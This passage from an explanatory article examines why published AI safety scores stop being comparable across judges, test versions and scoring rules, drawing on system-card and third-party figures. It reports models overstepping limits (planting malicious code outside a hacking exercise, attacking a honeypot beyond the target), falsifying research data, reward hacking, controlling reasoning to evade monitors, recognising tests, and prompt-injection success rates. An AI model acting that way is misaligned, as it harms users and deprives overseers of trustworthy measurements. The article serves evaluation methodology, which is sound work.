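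- The change from the previous month needs its own paired interval. The separate Wilson intervals for January (90.1% to 95.1%) and February (93.6% to 97.5%) overlap, so a reader who compared only those would miss what the paired test detects.
- The line should break wherever the judge, the scenarios or the counting rule changed. After a change of judge, the chart should show both judges' scores for the months on either side of the break.
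- Severe failures belong in a separate panel, as counts such as "6 of 40", with the limit that the shop has set for them.
- Below the line, the chart should show how many verdicts changed in each direction, next to the number that change between two runs of the same system.
- Marks along the time axis should give the dates of changes to the model, system prompt, refund rules and policy check.

Each point should also link to the scenario-level results and, for people with permission, to the traces. A reader who doubts the 96.0% can then start by checking the six severe failures.

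## How published safety scores stop being comparable

When the judge changes, the shop can correct its trend line by rescoring the old outputs it has kept. People outside a company usually have only the published scores, so they have to work out which ones are comparable.

### What has to match

Two scores from different dates are comparable if only the system tested and chance can explain the difference between them. The scenarios, the policy on what counts as unsafe, the judge and its counting rule, the harness, and settings such as reasoning effort must therefore be the same. If any of these has changed, the scores can be plotted on one trend line only if someone has run the old and new versions of the test on the same models, which is called a bridging measurement.

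These conditions are strict because a small change to a test can affect the score more than a new model does. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as planting harmful code in other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. If a tester had changed the instructions this way between testing two equally safe models, the second would have appeared 30 times safer.

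### OpenAI's scores from 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page meant to provide ongoing safety results, whereas its system cards describe each model at launch. OpenAI has since changed many of the tests behind its published results.

OpenAI's older "Standard" tests for disallowed content had become saturated, meaning that recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress. OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks instead, which use conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. On the mental health benchmark, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.684 and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.915, according to the GPT-5.2 system card. Anyone who compared a near-perfect Standard score with the later 0.684 would see an apparent drop in safety caused by the harder test.

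A trend line also has to follow one kind of model. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the score on the hateful content benchmark rose from 0.824 to 0.923 for the Thinking versions but fell from 0.897 to 0.802 for the Instant versions.

The GPT-5.1 figures may not describe the model that OpenAI launched, because OpenAI takes comparison values from the latest version of each older model. This helps customers choose between two current models, since OpenAI ran the same test on both. But the figures are a poor record of safety over time, because the published figure for an old model can change, and a later card doesn't show how safe the model was at launch.

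OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) announces a new jailbreak test in which an attacker adapts its approach over several turns of conversation. The previous test was based on StrongReject, a public set of harmful requests. OpenAI ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the new test and found a large improvement followed by a small one, so the new series began with three comparable points. But these results don't link the new series to the StrongReject scores.

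The counting rule can change as well. OpenAI's standard tests are scored on the model's final reply only, while its newer simulated conversations about mental health are scored on every reply. Suppose a model has 100 conversations of ten replies each, and ten of them contain one unsafe reply before the final one. The model scores 100% if only final replies count, 99% if the score is the share of safe replies, and 90% if one unsafe reply fails the whole conversation. OpenAI describes checking whether any reply breaks the rules, but it defines the published score as the share of safe replies.

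OpenAI also said it would leave two tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory, out of future cards until it had fixed them. Both test monitorability, which is how well a second model (the monitor) can detect certain behaviour by reading the first model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 did much worse than GPT-5 on both. When staff read the cases, they found that the monitor and the judge often applied different criteria. In many Memory cases, the model's reasoning openly used a planted hint and the monitor flagged it, but the judge counted this as a false alarm because the hint had not visibly biased the final answer.

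This is a good reason to repair the tests, but removing the tests with the worst results also raises the average. If five tests score 0.8 and two score 0.5, removing the two raises the average from 0.71 to 0.8. To keep the comparison fair, a company would have to recalculate the older models' averages without those two tests. It would also have to read the cases behind its good results as closely as those behind its bad ones.

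The monitor also changed, from GPT-5 Thinking in March to GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for the Astra card in September. Even the tests that OpenAI kept therefore don't have comparable scores across the two cards.

A trend line can exaggerate a real change when test conditions differ. OpenAI tests how often a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. A high score is a concern because a model with such control might be able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. The March card gives 0.3% for GPT-5.4, measured on reasoning 10,000 characters long, or roughly 2,500 tokens. The September card gives 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, measured on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, which is easier to control. The September card also gives figures for older models at the shorter length, 1.7% for GPT-5.5 and 16.1%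 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These show that control has increased sharply, but comparing 60.9% with 0.3% overstates the increase.

In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because policies, judges, datasets and other details change over time.

Even figures from the same month can differ. OpenAI built a test from the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and added a honeypot, a second copy of the answer in a part of the test system the model had no permission to attack. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time on what appears to be this test. The system card gives 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort, and an update on 22 September gives 59.6% for a slightly revised version. The 48% may reflect a different effort setting or a different definition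 of an attack. Astra scored 0% each time, so readers can rely on the ranking of the two models but not on an exact figure for Sol.

### A health score that falls or rises with the scoring rule

On the same day in September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. OpenAI didn't describe the fault or give the old scores in the change log, so later readers can't tell how much the fault affected the results. When Anthropic corrected its web-search scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6, it published both the old and new scores.

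HealthBench also had a larger break in its series. Longer replies tend to score higher because they have more chances to mention something the judge is looking for. The March card gives plain scores and average reply lengths, while the September card puts length-adjusted scores first. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies:

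adjusted score = plain score − 2.99 × (average length − 2,000)/500

This formula reproduces the adjusted scores in the September card, so anyone can apply it to the older models.

| Model | Plain score | Average length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 2,676 | 59.3 (calculated) |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6 | 3,311 | 54.8 (calculated) |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
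| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 scores 1.7 points higher than GPT-5.4 when both scores are adjusted in the same way. Comparing March's unadjusted score for GPT-5.4 with September's adjusted score for GPT-5.5 would wrongly suggest a drop from 62.6 to 56.5.

On the adjusted scale, GPT-5.2 is still one point ahead of Astra. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI's health advice has become worse, because the calculation corrects only for length, and OpenAI may have changed the judge or other settings between the two cards. The adjustment is also less reliable for unusual lengths. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model whose replies average 977 characters, writes shorter replies than those used to set the penalty. OpenAI would have to rerun GPT-5.2 under the September conditions to determine whether the advice has become worse.

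### Prompts chosen because they broke earlier models

A test can favour a new model even if every model gets the same prompts and the same judge. For the Astra card, attacker models wrote a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, following instructions to break earlier GPT models. The table gives the share of attacks that each model refused to help with.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
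|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI says that it expected the older models to do badly for this reason, and that their scores don't represent performance in real use.

Suppose the shop builds a new test from the 28 scenarios that its refund agent failed in January. The agent always fails 16 of them and has an even chance of passing each of the other 12, so it would pass about 6 of the 28, or 21%. A rival agent that also passes 93% of scenarios overall, but tends to fail different ones, would pass about 26, or 93%. The two agents are equally safe, but the rival's score on the new test would be more than four times as high.

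Astra is probably much harder to break than its predecessors, but this table can't show by how much. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra is less likely to have learned to refuse these particular attacks, but the prompts still target the older models' weaknesses. Tests where the attacker adapts to the model being tested are fairer, and Astra also did better than earlier models on those.

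Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, also tested Sol and Astra with 1,810 prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. It had collected these attacks by April 2026, before either model came out. Within 15 attempts, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards enabled. This threefold improvement is a better guide to what a new attacker would find than the rise from 5.8% to 97.3%, though it doesn't refute that rise, which was on a different kind of attack.

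Tests of accuracy can have the same bias. OpenAI measures factual errors using conversations in which users reported an error by an earlier model, and checks whether the new model repeats it. The new model could look far more reliable even if it makes just as many errors in different places.

To avoid the problem, a tester can choose the prompts before seeing any model's answers, or put the same effort into breaking each model. OpenAI took the first approach for the GPT-5.4 card. It had the new model regenerate the last reply in a broad sample of recent conversations, and estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy. The way such a sample is chosen doesn't favour the new model, but the sample goes out of date as people start using the model for other things, so a later one may give a different rate for the same model.

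### Models that recognise a test

A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves better than it would otherwise, its score improves without any benefit to users. The size of the effect depends on how often this happens:

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × u + a × t

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never fails when it does. If the share of runs in which it recognises the test rises from 5% to 50% between two versions, the measured failure rate falls from 9.5% to 5%, even though the model's behaviour in use hasn't changed.

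Recent measurements vary widely between tests. In simulated coding work at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed signs of awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, it found them in 50.6% of Astra's runs. The November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

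Apollo also tested whether the models would falsify data in a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Astra falsified data as often as Sol when it didn't recognise the test, and never when it did, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs to get such a low rate. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in at most about half of the runs across Apollo's tests, so written awareness alone probably can't explain the difference. But Astra may have recognised tests without mentioning it, and Apollo concludes that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way.

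OpenAI tried to remove the effect from its coding simulation by leaving out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. This is somewhat reassuring, but the filter only catches awareness that appears in the written reasoning. Astra tends to write less reasoning than Sol, sometimes none, and has more control over what it writes.

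Awareness can also make a score worse, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may take risks it would avoid elsewhere. The AI Security Institute doesn't yet know how much this explains Astra's attacks in the hacking exercises. A rising rate of awareness therefore makes a trend harder to interpret, but isn't enough by itself to tell whether the scores are too high or too low.

GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models improve. That would follow if awareness of being tested had raised the newer model's scores. The scores are compatible with this but don't establish it, so a system card should report how often the model showed this awareness next to each test result.

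### An independent dashboard

A system card mostly compares a company's new model with its own older ones, on tests the company chooses. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes the short testing periods and limited access that outside testers get, and quotes one person's view that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could compare Astra's awareness only with GPT-5.5's because Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning.

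In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public dashboard with 17 benchmarks for models from many companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. The rate of successful prompt injection within 15 attempts ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

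Differences this large between models on the same benchmark are hard to dismiss, but small ones need more information to interpret. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the reward hacking benchmark has 25 scenarios. With one run per scenario, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4%, so the 0.8% rate must come from repeated runs or partial scores. Neither news report gives the number of runs, the judge or the exact model snapshots. Without these, a reader can't calculate whether 0.8% and 4.1% differ by more than chance would explain, or repeat the test later.

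The Astra card is more informative in some places. OpenAI names the model it used as a monitor and gives 95% intervals for the fixed jailbreak prompts. But for older models, the card refers only to the "latest versions", so its record of the systems compared is also incomplete.

Combining figures from the two sources is also risky. Gray Swan's 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and the tracker's 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon both describe prompt injection within 15 attempts, but the attacks may be different. The Astra card also contains a third figure, from OpenAI's own test, in which Astra withstood 99.79% of hidden attacks. This figure is an average over single attempts, so it would look better than a 15-attempt figure even if the attacks were identical.

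Trends in the tracker's scores will also be hard to interpret. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, warns that attackers are becoming more sophisticated, for instance with long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions. If Gray Swan adds such attacks, new scores will no longer be comparable with December's. If it doesn't, the tracker will measure resistance only to old attacks.

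### Replacing tests and keeping a fixed core

Saturation is a good reason to replace a test. If the refund agent passes 396 of the shop's 400 scenarios and the next version passes all 400, the four changed verdicts are too few for the improvement to be statistically significant. OpenAI retired two prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them, and Astra has already reached 99.99% on one of the newer tests.

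Leakage into training is an even better reason. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.4 card that those two prompt injection tests came from the same data it had used for training, and therefore didn't measure how the model would handle new attacks. Any published test can also leak less directly, because its questions may end up in later models' training data. A high score may then mean only that the model has seen the questions.

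A saturated test can still detect a decline. If the agent passed everything before, six new failures are enough for a statistically significant result. OpenAI, for example, noticed that the GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks and, before release, changed what they refuse. It also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on new models. A fixed core of tests also prevents anyone from quietly dropping a test after a bad result.

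The shop can have both by setting aside 100 of its scenarios as a private core that it never uses to adjust the agent, and replacing the other 300 as needed. The core will become less informative if staff tune the agent to it or the model learns to recognise it, so it should serve only as an alarm, like the monthly line. The newer scenarios are better for finding what the agent still gets wrong.

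### How to bridge an old test and a new one

When the shop replaces its scenarios, it should run the old and new sets on the same versions of the agent for a while. Suppose it gets these pass rates:

| Version of the agent | Old scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| March | 94% | 82% |
| June | 96% | 88% |
| September | Not run | 91% |

Because the shop also ran the June agent on the new scenarios, it can see that the pass rate on them rose from 88% to 91% between June and September. It should then check whether this rise is larger than chance would produce. If the shop had only the 96% and the 91%, the agent would have seemed to become less safe.

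Subtracting a constant doesn't work here, just as it doesn't after a change of judge, because the gap between the two sets was 12 points in March and 8 in June. It is better to draw a separate line for each set, with a few months of overlap. If the two sets had ranked the March and June agents in opposite orders, they would probably be measuring different things, and even a more complicated conversion would be misleading.

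In September, OpenAI slightly updated five alignment tests. To link the old and new scores, it ran the new versions on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which had already been tested on the old ones. On the test that measures whether a model tries to get around a safety check that has just blocked its action, Sol's rate went from 5% on the old version to 7.3% on the new one. Without Sol's second result, readers might have attributed an increase of that size in another model to the model rather than to the change in the test.

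Astra scored zero on both versions, so its results don't show whether the new version is harder. A bridge works best with models that sometimes fail, and with several of them, because a single model shows the shift at only one level of safety. The tester also needs to run a fixed snapshot of each model several times. Otherwise, a silent update or chance may account for part of the shift.

Scores from different test sets can sometimes be compared if the same model was run on both. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks (0.063%), and GPT-6 Sol later had 42 in a different set of 50,319 (0.083%). OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on both sets, and its rates were almost the same, at 0.135% and 0.131%. The sets were therefore about equally difficult, at least for that model, so it is reasonable to compare Astra with GPT-6 Sol. These rates have no shared baseline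 with those in older system cards, and OpenAI has since raised the number of misbehaviour categories it tracks from 6 to 11.

When the scenarios change, the shop has to run the old agent on the new ones to compare scores, and it has to do so before the provider withdraws the old model. A new judge doesn't require new runs.
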